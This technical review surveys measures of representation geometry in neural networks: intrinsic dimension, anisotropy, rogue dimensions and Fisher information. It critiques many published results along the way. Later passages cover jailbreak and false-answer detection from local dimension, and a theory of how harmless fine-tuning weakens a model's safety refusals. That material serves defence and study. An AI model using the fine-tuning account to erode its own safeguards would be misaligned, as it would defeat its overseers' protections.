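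The main correlation comes from only 14 networks, which differ in architecture and depth as well as in dimension. Among the ResNets it was higher, at 0.99, but those five networks differ mainly in depth. Ansuini and colleagues also treat TwoNN estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, so the highest dimensions they report may be too low. All 14 networks learned from class labels. A classifier benefits from discarding differences between two photographs of the same breed of dog, which lowers the dimension, but a network used for many later tasks may need those differences.

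### IdEst and self-supervised image models

Mordacq and colleagues tested whether the rule also holds for networks trained without class labels. Their score, IdEst, is the minimum-spanning-tree estimate computed from 50,000 images. They applied it to 33 pretrained image models, including some trained to match images with captions, and compared the scores with linear-probe accuracy. Models with lower estimated dimension tended to have higher accuracy, with Spearman correlations of about −0.8 across four datasets. The correlation for ImageNet, reported in the paper's appendix, was −0.74, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. The models trained with captions fitted the pattern worst.

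The comparison favours IdEst, because Garrido and colleagues recommend RankMe only for comparing runs of the same method. Model size could also explain part of the correlation. In the DINOv2 family, for instance, probe accuracy rises from 80.4% for the smallest model to 86.2% for the largest. Other researchers ran a broader test, comparing 260 vision models.

Choosing among versions of the same network is a fairer test of the scores. Mordacq and colleagues trained models using several self-supervised methods with different settings, then used each score to select one model from the full pool. The table gives the selected models' ImageNet probe accuracy in percent. ViT stands for vision transformer.

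| Method and network | Worst and best available | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by LiDAR | Chosen by IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5, 69.1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ViT-S | 48.4, 69.1 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9, 68.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-B | 49.0, 66.5 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

Choosing models by IdEst avoided the bad ones in every case and worked best for I-JEPA, but choosing by RankMe found the best VICReg model. Computing IdEst for the largest DINOv2 model took 13 minutes, compared with 323 minutes for training a linear probe.

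During DINO's training, IdEst fell while RankMe rose. The two trends are compatible, since a representation can need fewer coordinates while curving through more directions, as the helix does. (IdEst was not informative during the first ten epochs.)

#### The bound behind the score

Mordacq and colleagues justify IdEst with a bound from Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. Its logic is that of nearest neighbours. If N training points lie on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a test point to the nearest of them shrinks on average as N^(−1/d). Suppose the classifier is right on every training point, and that its output, the true labels and the loss can change only at limited rates as one moves along the surface. The test error then cannot exceed the distance times a constant that depends on those rates:

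error ≤ K × N^(−1/d).

With a million training images, N^(−1/d) is 0.32 for d = 12 and 0.56 for d = 24. This doubling of d loosens the bound by less than a factor of two, which a difference in K between two models could easily outweigh. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model with a higher dimension may still make fewer errors. Mordacq and colleagues acknowledge this and call IdEst an indicator of accuracy, not a perfect predictor.

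The assumption of a perfect fit to the training data needs checking first, because a linear probe trained for ten epochs on all of ImageNet probably does not fit every label. Without this assumption, a collapsed network would get the lowest score. An encoder that maps every image to the same short curve has a dimension of 1, and IdEst would rank it above any useful model. The bound does not apply to such an encoder if images with different labels land on the same points, since no classifier could then fit the training data. Reporting the probe's training accuracy next to the dimension would expose this failure, but that requires labels.

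Mordacq and colleagues reject TwoNN partly because self-supervised representations are not independent draws, but the bound and the theorem on the growth of minimum spanning trees both assume independent draws.

The constant K also matters in practice. Konz and Mazurowski trained six convolutional networks on two-class tasks with 500 to 1,750 images each, drawn from seven medical and four ordinary image datasets. Within each domain, test loss rose with the dimension of the training images. But at similar dimensions and sample sizes, networks did much worse on medical images. They attribute the gap to "label sharpness", the largest ratio of label difference to distance between two images. It was about 2.5 times as high for medical datasets, where a small tumour can change the label of an otherwise similar scan. Requests to a language model may resemble the medical case, because changing one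 word can make a harmless request harmful. Label sharpness can't be measured without labels, so a score based on dimension alone can't account for it.

### Dimension profiles of language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that intrinsic dimension peaks partway through a language model's layers, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for low dimension. They ran 20-token extracts from three text collections through five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and took the last token's vector at every layer. Their estimator, GRIDE, extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours by comparing the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours. The estimated dimension was in the tens at every layer, although each vector had 4,096 entries. It peaked between about layers 7 and 20 of 32 in four of the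 models, and between about layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT.

Probes for grammar and coherence, and linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, reached or approached their best accuracy at the peak. Information about surface details, such as sentence length, declined. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer. The dimension also rose during Pythia's training, whereas IdEst fell as DINO improved.

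Models with higher peaks tended to predict text better. The correlation between peak height and surprisal (the average negative log probability of the next token) was −0.46, with a p-value of 0.09. The layer where the peak began correlated more strongly with surprisal, at 0.65, so models with earlier peaks also tended to predict text better. Both correlations come from 15 combinations of five models and three text collections, so they include only five independent models.

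These results are consistent with those of Ansuini and colleagues, whose correlation concerned the last hidden layer. In their image classifiers, intrinsic dimension also peaked in the earlier layers, and training raised that peak. Together, the two studies rule out the claim that lower intrinsic dimension is better at every layer. The training objective may matter as well. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports qualitatively different profiles for an image classifier and a model trained to complete images. Some researchers have used training losses designed to raise local dimension.

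The choice of points can reverse the result within a single model. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, computed the dimension of all the tokens within each prompt, instead of the last tokens of many prompts. They used 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens and four of the same model families. Shuffling raised the peak, and prompts with a higher dimension had higher surprisal. They argue that the tokens of a coherent prompt have a low dimension because they share a subject, while last tokens from thousands of unrelated texts reflect the variety of the whole collection. A reported rise in "the dimension of layer 15" is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers state which points they used.

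### Scoring a single input

Researchers first used local dimension to flag suspicious inputs in work on adversarial images. Early studies cited by Ansuini and colleagues found that networks were more robust to adversarial changes where local dimension was low. The reasoning is that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. An adversarial change pushes an image off that surface into a region where its neighbours lie in many different directions, so its local dimension should be unusually high. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models to flag false answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training.

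#### Truthfulness

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) had Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For every answer, they took the last token's vector at a middle layer and estimated the local dimension around it from 500 neighbours, using the Levina–Bickel method with a correction for uneven density. They expected false answers to have a higher dimension because such answers combine a human prompt with text unlike human writing.

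The score needs no labelled answers and separated correct from incorrect answers moderately well. For Llama-2-7B without worked examples in the prompt, its average AUROC was 0.746. The best competitor was semantic entropy, which samples ten answers per question and measures how much their meanings vary. It reached 0.694. A classifier trained on 3,000 labelled answers per dataset reached 0.614. The score's advantage over semantic entropy shrank to 0.01 or less when the prompt included five worked examples. For the 13-billion-parameter model on one dataset, semantic entropy did better (0.781 against 0.769).

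Yin and colleagues choose the layer just after the one with the highest total dimension. Applying this rule takes no labels, but labels influenced its design, because Yin and colleagues arrived at it by noticing that detection accuracy peaked one or two layers after dimension did. The 500 neighbours are a quarter of the 2,000 answers, so the estimate is not very local.

Answer length is a possible confounder. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if its word overlap with a reference answer passed a threshold, and a correct but wordy answer can fail this test. If longer answers also have a higher dimension, the score could partly measure wordiness. Yin and colleagues also found that dimension tends to rise during instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A dimension threshold set before tuning could therefore flag more answers as false afterwards, even if the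 model was no less accurate.

#### Jailbreak prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues used the dimension of a prompt's tokens to detect malicious prompts before the model answers. They computed the dimension at each layer of Llama-3-8B and trained a logistic regression on these values, which requires labelled prompts even though computing the dimension does not. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token as decoded from each layer. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy on three datasets.

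| Dataset | Dimension, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | Dimension, 100–500 tokens | Entropy, 100–500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 |

Two ready-made safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, scored between 0.52 and 0.80 on the longer prompts. Neither was trained on these datasets, while the logistic regression was trained on 80% of each one.

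Entropy did better than dimension everywhere except on the longer prompts in the Jailbreak dataset. On that dataset's shorter prompts, dimension was only slightly better than guessing. Short prompts give TwoNN-style estimators few points, but that can't fully explain the result, because dimension remained fairly accurate at the same lengths on the other two datasets. The classifier may have relied on some feature of the longer Jailbreak prompts that has little to do with malice.

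Topic and style are a particular problem for the Attack dataset. Its source contained only jailbreak prompts, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the benign examples from the Pile, a general collection of web pages, papers and code. A classifier could therefore do well by distinguishing instructions from ordinary documents. Limiting both classes to 500–1,000 tokens reduces differences in length but doesn't eliminate them. However, classifiers trained on one dataset transferred fairly well to others, which would be surprising if each had learned only features specific to its own source. A stricter test would pair each jailbreak with a harmless request of the same length, topic and format.

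Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *CurvaLID* that their system detects about 99% of adversarial prompts, but it depends even more on labels. They train a small convolutional network to tell which of several benign datasets a prompt comes from. For each new prompt, they estimate a local dimension from its position among its neighbours in that network's features, and measure how sharply direction changes from one word vector to the next. A classifier trained on prompts labelled benign or adversarial then combines the two measures. They score whole prompts because the nearest neighbours of single tokens were often stop words such as "the", which carry little meaning.

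A network trained to recognise particular benign datasets may place any unfamiliar text far from them, so some of the 99% could reflect unfamiliar sources instead of hostile intent. Testing the network on harmless prompts from a dataset it had never seen would help to distinguish these explanations. The features also come from the small network, not from the language model that receives the prompt, so even a perfect detector would provide no evidence about the quality of the language model's representations.

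## Anisotropy

Researchers have used the words anisotropy and isotropy for at least three quantities that can disagree completely. Kulkarni and colleagues note that earlier work on language models used several such metrics without establishing how they relate. The most common measure of anisotropy depends almost entirely on where the representations lie relative to the origin. Intrinsic dimension and centred effective rank do not depend on this, because adding the same vector to every representation changes neither the distances between them nor their centred spectrum.

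### Three definitions

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen words. The cosine of two vectors is x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would average 0. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, and Ethayarajh concluded that the word vectors occupy a narrow cone. A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the average for random words. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" would mean they are very similar if random words averaged 0, but if random words averaged 0.99, the two occurrences would be less similar than an average random pair.

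An older measure comes from work on static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, built it on a sum that Arora and colleagues had called the partition function. For a direction c of length one,

Z(c) = Σ exp(c·x),

where the sum runs over all the vectors x. The partition ratio is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, so it is 1 if no direction is special. Nobody can check every direction, so Mu and Viswanath try only the eigenvectors of XᵀX.

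Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define isotropy as equal variance in every direction. Their algorithm normalises the covariance eigenvalues, measures their distance from a list of ones and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Most of these steps cancel out, leaving

IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1)/(d − 1).

IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale, and it is just as sensitive to one dominant direction.

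### A shared offset is not an uneven spread

The four points (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1) and (9, −1) form a small square around (10, 0) and lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. Their average cosine is 0.99 if pairs are drawn with replacement. Subtracting the mean moves the points to (±1, ±1) and reduces the average cosine to 0, but does not change the square's shape. The table also includes the toy points (±3, ±1), which have 90% of their variance in one direction.

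| Points | Mean cosine (isotropic = 0) | Partition ratio (isotropic = 1) | IsoScore (isotropic = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square around (10, 0) | 0.99 | 0.000000002 | 1 |
| Same square, centred | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| (±3, ±1) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Mean cosine gives the stretched points a perfect score of zero. The average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of the average unit vector, which is zero whenever the directions cancel out, so mean cosine can detect only a shared direction. The partition ratio responds to both the offset and the stretching, but it also depends on scale. Doubling every vector in the centred square lowers it from 0.97 to 0.79.

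Rudman and colleagues ran six tests on these and other measures, and mean cosine passed only the rotation test. They derived the tests from their own definition of isotropy, so their own measure, IsoScore, was almost certain to pass all six. An offset can also matter in itself, for instance to a search engine that ranks documents by raw cosine.

Real models can also have similar offsets but very different spreads. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.99 for both of the language models OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But at the layers the paper examines, it takes 3,477 principal components to hold 98% of the variance in OPT and two in Qwen3.

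The choice of measure has already changed a conclusion. Ethayarajh found that anisotropy generally grows with depth, but Rudman and colleagues found no significant fall in IsoScore from earlier to later layers in GPT-2, BERT and two related models, although all the scores were below 0.18. The offset may grow with depth while the unevenness of the variance stays much the same. (Rudman and colleagues also measured lower mean cosines than earlier studies, and suggest sampling noise, since some of those studies used only 1,000 pairs. But the standard error of an average of 1,000 independent cosines is at most about 0.03, so differences in the text or the choice of words seem a likelier explanation.)

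### Rogue dimensions

The offset in GPT-2 is very uneven across coordinates. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of the model's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the mean cosine. The cosine between u and v is the sum of uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖) over all coordinates i, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

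In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the mean cosine. In two layers of XLNet, another early language model, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%. That coordinate averaged 180 in the last layer, while the others averaged about −0.1. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. They resemble the massive activations that distort effective rank, but they can be large for nearly every token rather than only a few.

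A large constant coordinate would raise every cosine without changing which pairs look most alike, but rogue dimensions also vary a lot, so they can change that ranking too. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. For GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed.

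They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predicted words changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine barely affected the predictions. BERT showed a milder mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine and its effect on predictions. Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a cosine between two tokens could largely reflect punctuation and position.

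A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity on four datasets. With raw vectors, agreement tended to fall sharply in the last layers. Earlier researchers had taken this drop as evidence that those layers held poorer or more specialised representations. After standardisation, cosines from the last layers matched human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance.

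Standardising is an invertible affine map, so, like whitening, it leaves the same linear classifiers available. The information about word meaning was therefore present before standardising, but raw cosine measured it poorly. The same caution applies to *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models* (Hakim, Roy and Rahman, 2025), which reports that models such as ProtBERT use only 2 to 14 dimensions. Those figures come from mean cosine and IsoScore, so they show only that a few directions dominate.

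### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Early explanations attributed anisotropy to the many rare tokens in a vocabulary, whose vectors training tends to push in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes, which rare tokens should affect much less. All of these models had a high mean cosine in at least one layer, and the ones that worked purely with characters or bytes seemed to have the highest. Speech models had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested were close to isotropic.

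Godey and colleagues suspect that anisotropy comes from the attention mechanism, in which the dot product of one token's query vector with another token's key vector determines how much the first attends to the second. They passed random inputs through an untrained transformer block and found that the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs. Adding a large shared offset to the inputs made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. As a BERT model trained, its average query and average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. This made their dot products larger in magnitude and attention sharper. On this account, models become anisotropic because they need sharp attention.

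This evidence does not establish that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. Two of the vision transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, MiT and ViT, had little anisotropy by their measure, and the analysis of training covers a single run. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) identify clearer exceptions in the larger Pythia language models, whose embeddings are isotropic. They trace this to the final layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. This step can shrink a rogue dimension or cancel an offset.

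The two papers may therefore both be partly right. The Pythia models are counterexamples to the claim that every transformer ends up with anisotropic representations, but attention may still tend to produce an offset in earlier layers, which the final normalisation may then remove. A developer who compares two models at the last layer should at least say whether the representations were measured before or after the final normalisation.

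Training data may also contribute. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) found that the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens. The correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. It was about −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which were trained with a different objective on a more balanced mix of languages. The paper also found unusually strong gradients along directions extracted from the activations, so training may reinforce directions that are already prominent.

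### Does removing anisotropy help?

Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean from static word vectors and then removed the top few principal components, about one per hundred dimensions. This raised the partition ratio from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. The top two components largely encoded word frequency.

Correlations with human ratings of word similarity improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points on a scale of 100. The largest gain was for GloVe on rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0. Scores on sentence similarity rose by 4% on average over 21 datasets, but scores on word analogies barely improved.

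Most of these tasks use cosine to compare vectors, so the gains mainly show that cosine works better without an offset or a frequency signal. The gains in text classification are harder to explain this way. For that task, Mu and Viswanath trained neural networks on the vectors, and performance improved in 34 of 40 cases. Better-scaled inputs may have made the networks easier to train, as good conditioning can for a linear probe.

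A model whose representations lie in a narrow cone can still distinguish between inputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove under standard assumptions that different prompts almost surely give different last-token representations. The proof doesn't establish how far apart these representations are, and it doesn't cover quantized models. According to Holmström and colleagues, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found in a study of text clustering that anisotropy had limited impact on how expressive sentence representations were.

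Anisotropy can be desirable when representations need to form clusters. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that the best arrangement for isotropy is incompatible with the best arrangement for clusters. Suppose a model maps its inputs to four perfectly tight clusters, one per class, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Four points span at most three directions once centred, so the participation ratio is at most 3 and IsoScore is at most 2/4,095, or about 0.0005. By these metrics, the model would look almost completely collapsed even though it separates the four classes perfectly. Mickus and colleagues caution that their argument concerns idealised optima, and that encouraging isotropy could still be a reasonable way to stop a model from tying its representations too closely to one set of classes.

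Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT with an added loss term that can raise or lower isotropy. Decreasing isotropy improved performance on most of the tasks and models they considered, in contrast to the findings of several earlier studies. Because they changed isotropy directly, their experiment is better evidence about cause than a comparison of existing models. But fine-tuning prepares a model for one task at a time, and tight clusters should help most in that setting.

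### Isotropy cliffs

*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Rudman, extends this work to newer and larger models. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks to five Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and computed IsoScore at each layer from the last token of every prompt. IsoScore rose slowly, peaked in the middle or later layers at only about 0.012, and then dropped sharply from one layer to the next. At the same point, questions with the same correct answer began to cluster. For example, on one set of questions, decoding an answer directly from a layer of Qwen3-8B gave 33% accuracy before the drop and 96% after it.

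Accuracy was higher when IsoScore dropped more steeply. Across combinations of benchmark, prompt format and number of worked examples, the Spearman correlation between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy was −0.84 for all models together and between −0.78 and −0.92 within each model. The change in intrinsic dimension had a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy. The result is not entirely label-free, because Coskun and colleagues chose the layers partly by looking at where the correct answers began to cluster.

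They also tried to prevent the drop. Using 4,000 questions, they found the ten leading principal components at a layer, removed them, and tested the model on 1,000 new questions. Removing the components in layers before the drop barely changed accuracy, but removing them just after it cut accuracy by up to 40%. However, Qwen3-8B rebuilt most of the lost structure in later layers and ended with only a small loss in accuracy.

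Coskun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the drop in isotropy causes better performance. However, deleting the leading components does more than raise isotropy. If the answer choices form four clusters that dominate the variance, those components encode the answer, so deleting them also removes the answer. A cleaner test would raise isotropy by shrinking those directions instead of removing them. The experiment does show that a treatment that improved static word vectors can seriously harm a language model's performance.

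### Broken instruments and working models

Anisotropy can mislead researchers who use geometry to study how a model works, even if it does the model no harm. Holmström and colleagues examined this problem in measures of cross-lingual sharing, the extent to which a model represents different languages in the same way. They computed four such measures for 21 models from five families, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. As an outside check, they gave each model a transfer score by fine-tuning it on English and testing it on up to nine other languages in five tasks.

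One measure, GMM dominance, keeps only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fits a statistical model to each language's activations, and counts the tokens that match another language's model better than their own language's. Another, interlingual local overlap (ILO), uses all the dimensions and checks how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages.

| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | Transfer score | Components kept by GMM dominance |
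|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 |

The multilingual XGLM shares no more between languages than OPT, which was trained mostly on English, according to GMM dominance, but it is much closer to BLOOM according to ILO and transfer. High GMM dominance scores are also misleading. At the layers with these scores, linear probes could not identify the language from the two components that the method keeps, but they identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy from the components it discards. The models encoded the language in directions with little variance, so the absence of language information in two components did not mean that the whole representation was shared across languages.

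Holmström and colleagues also criticise centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall similarity structure of two sets of representations. Its scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 and had a correlation of just 0.14 with transfer. They suggest that the cone's shared direction inflates these scores. But CKA normally starts from centred data, as in Coskun and colleagues' definition, and centring removes the shared offset, so a few directions of very high variance seem a more likely cause.

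Two measures performed better. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) compares how each neuron responds to translated sentences, and because a correlation subtracts the mean, an offset cannot affect it. ANC's correlation with transfer was 0.84. ILO had the highest correlation with transfer, 0.90, and subtracting the mean changed its value by only 0.003 on average. ILO was also the only measure whose link with transfer remained statistically significant when Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family. Its advantage may partly reflect its similarity to the outcome, since both depend on how closely languages mix in the representations.

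The Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models transferred best between languages and were also among the most anisotropic, with a mean cosine of 0.99 and nearly all their variance in two directions. Their anisotropy made GMM dominance invalid for them but did not make them worse at the task. This is a counterexample to the idea that a highly anisotropic model must have poor representations, though five model families are too few to show that anisotropy helps transfer. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting mean cosine and the number of principal components alongside any geometric measure of sharing, so that readers can tell when a score might be an artefact.

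## Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model is to small changes, whereas effective rank, intrinsic dimension and anisotropy describe where its representations lie. Two models with the same spectrum can respond very differently to such changes, so Fisher information could in principle add information that the geometric scores lack.

### From a small step to a change in the output

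Let p(y|θ) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a fixed input, where θ is any list of numbers that one could change. The gradient s = ∇ log p(y|θ), known as the score, gives the rate at which the log probability of y changes with each number in θ. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[s sᵀ],

where the average runs over answers drawn from the model's own distribution.

Its link to the output comes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a small step δ, the divergence between the old and new outputs is the average of log p(y|θ) − log p(y|θ+δ). Expand the second logarithm to second order:

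log p(y|θ+δ) ≈ log p(y|θ) + sᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(∇² log p)δ.

The first-order term averages to zero, because Σ p s = Σ ∇p and the probabilities always sum to 1. The second derivative equals ∇²p/p − s sᵀ. Its first part averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves −F. The result is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

A two-class logistic classifier shows how this works. It answers yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). The score with respect to the weights is (1 − p)x for yes and −px for no, so

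F = [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] xxᵀ = p(1 − p) xxᵀ.

For the toy input x = (3, 1) and the probe w = (0, 1), w·x = 1, p = 0.73 and p(1 − p) = 0.197. If a change in the weights raises w·x by 0.1, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.00098, and the true value is 0.00097. For a change of 2, it predicts 0.39 in either direction, but the true values are 0.27 for an increase and 0.46 for a decrease.

### Weights, inputs and activations

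The same classifier also has Fisher information over its inputs, p(1 − p) wwᵀ, with the roles of x and w swapped. At the toy point, the largest eigenvalue over the weights is 1.97, in the direction (3, 1), while the largest over the inputs is 0.197, in the direction (0, 1). "The Fisher information of the model" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether it is over the weights or the inputs.

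In a network that ends in a softmax, which converts output scores to probabilities p, every version of the Fisher information has the form JᵀHJ. H is the Fisher matrix of the output scores, diag(p) − ppᵀ, and J holds the derivatives of those scores with respect to the quantity being varied.

| Small change in | Typical disturbance | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, quantization | Fragile: small weight changes alter the output. To a statistician, informative: the answers reveal a lot about the weights |
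| Inputs | Noise, adversarial edits | Fragile: similar inputs get different outputs |
| Activations | Noise or steering at one layer | Influential: the output depends on these directions |

A high value never indicates that the model is confident. When one answer has nearly all the probability, H is close to zero, which usually makes all three matrices small too.

Fisher information with respect to the weights can be interpreted in two ways, even for a single input. According to *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019), a high value indicates that the weights are poorly adjusted to the data, or equivalently that the model could learn a lot from the data. The paper uses high values to flag unusual inputs.

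### True and empirical Fisher information

Fisher information is defined using answers sampled from the model, so computing it requires no labels. Many researchers instead use the given target for each input, which gives the empirical Fisher. In the logistic example, this replaces p(1 − p) with (1 − p)² if the target is yes and with p² if it is no. At p = 0.99, the true coefficient is 0.0099. The empirical coefficient is 0.0001 if the prediction is correct, 99 times lower, and 0.98 if it is wrong, 99 times higher. The empirical Fisher therefore depends heavily on how well the model fits the targets.

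Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher can differ greatly from the true Fisher. As a model fits its data better, the true Fisher becomes a better approximation of the curvature of the training loss, while the empirical Fisher goes to zero. The two agree at the best-fitting weights if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity, but large networks rarely meet both conditions. High accuracy does not guarantee agreement either, since in the paper's logistic-regression examples the matrices agreed for a model with 73% accuracy and disagreed for models with at least 85%.

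Saving computation is a poor reason to use the targets, since sampling one answer per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. The terms are also used inconsistently. Some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the label-free matrix computed on a sample of inputs, and Kunstner and colleagues cite machine-learning papers that call the version with targets simply "the Fisher". The only safe way to tell which matrix was used is to check whether the answers were sampled from the model or taken from the dataset.

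For language models, we must also choose whether y is the next token or a whole response. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and in the true Fisher each extra token adds its own contribution. The total can therefore rise just because a model's answers get longer.

### Trace, top eigenvalue and blocks

A model with n weights has an n by n Fisher matrix, which is far too large to store for a language model, so researchers summarise it. Two summaries are the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the top eigenvalue, λ₁. A step of length η in a random direction causes an expected KL divergence of η² × trace/(2n), and a step of the same length in the worst direction causes a divergence of η²λ₁/2. Suppose a model has a billion weights, a trace of 200 and a top eigenvalue of 100. A random step of length 0.1 causes an average divergence of about 10⁻⁹, and the worst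 step of that length causes a divergence of 0.5. Fine-tuning does not move the weights in random directions, so a small average divergence is weak evidence that fine-tuning will barely change the model's outputs.

Another shortcut is to compute a separate block for each weight matrix and ignore how the blocks interact. This preserves the trace but not the estimated KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after a weight change. For example, if two weights in different matrices have the same effect on the output, their Fisher matrix might have a 1 in all four entries. The estimated divergence is then 2 if both weights increase by 1, and 0 if one increases by 1 and the other decreases by 1. With separate blocks, the estimate is 1 in both cases.

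The trace and the top eigenvalue also depend on the model's parameterization. Suppose a classifier computes w·x as a × b × x, with x = 1 and both weights a and b equal to 1. The trace is 0.197 × (a² + b²), or 0.39. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, every output is the same, but the trace and top eigenvalue are both 50 times as large. The same rescaling is possible in a real network wherever multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, as with the common ReLU unit. The trace and top eigenvalue change because rescaling alters which weight changes have length 1, even though a given change in the function still has the same effect on the output distribution.

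Natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F, largely avoids this dependence. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) shows that its updates stay approximately invariant even with the empirical Fisher, but the trace does not share this invariance. Fisher information over inputs doesn't have the problem, because it depends only on the function from inputs to outputs.

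### A theory of how fine-tuning erodes safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses Fisher information over weights to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. It treats safe behaviour as a distribution of ideal responses to certain prompts, and measures damage by the fall in their average log probability. If the original model matches the ideal distribution exactly, this damage equals a KL divergence, so for small updates it is about ½ δᵀFδ. (An appendix replaces exact matching with a weaker local condition.)

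The theory needs three further conditions. Nearly all the Fisher information must lie in a few sharp directions. The first fine-tuning gradient g must point almost entirely away from them. And the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path towards them. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps for a time t, the weights move by

δ(t) = −t g + ½ t² (∇g)g + …

The first term lies mostly outside the sharp directions, but the second has a component along them, so the distance travelled along them grows as t². The damage is quadratic in that distance, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

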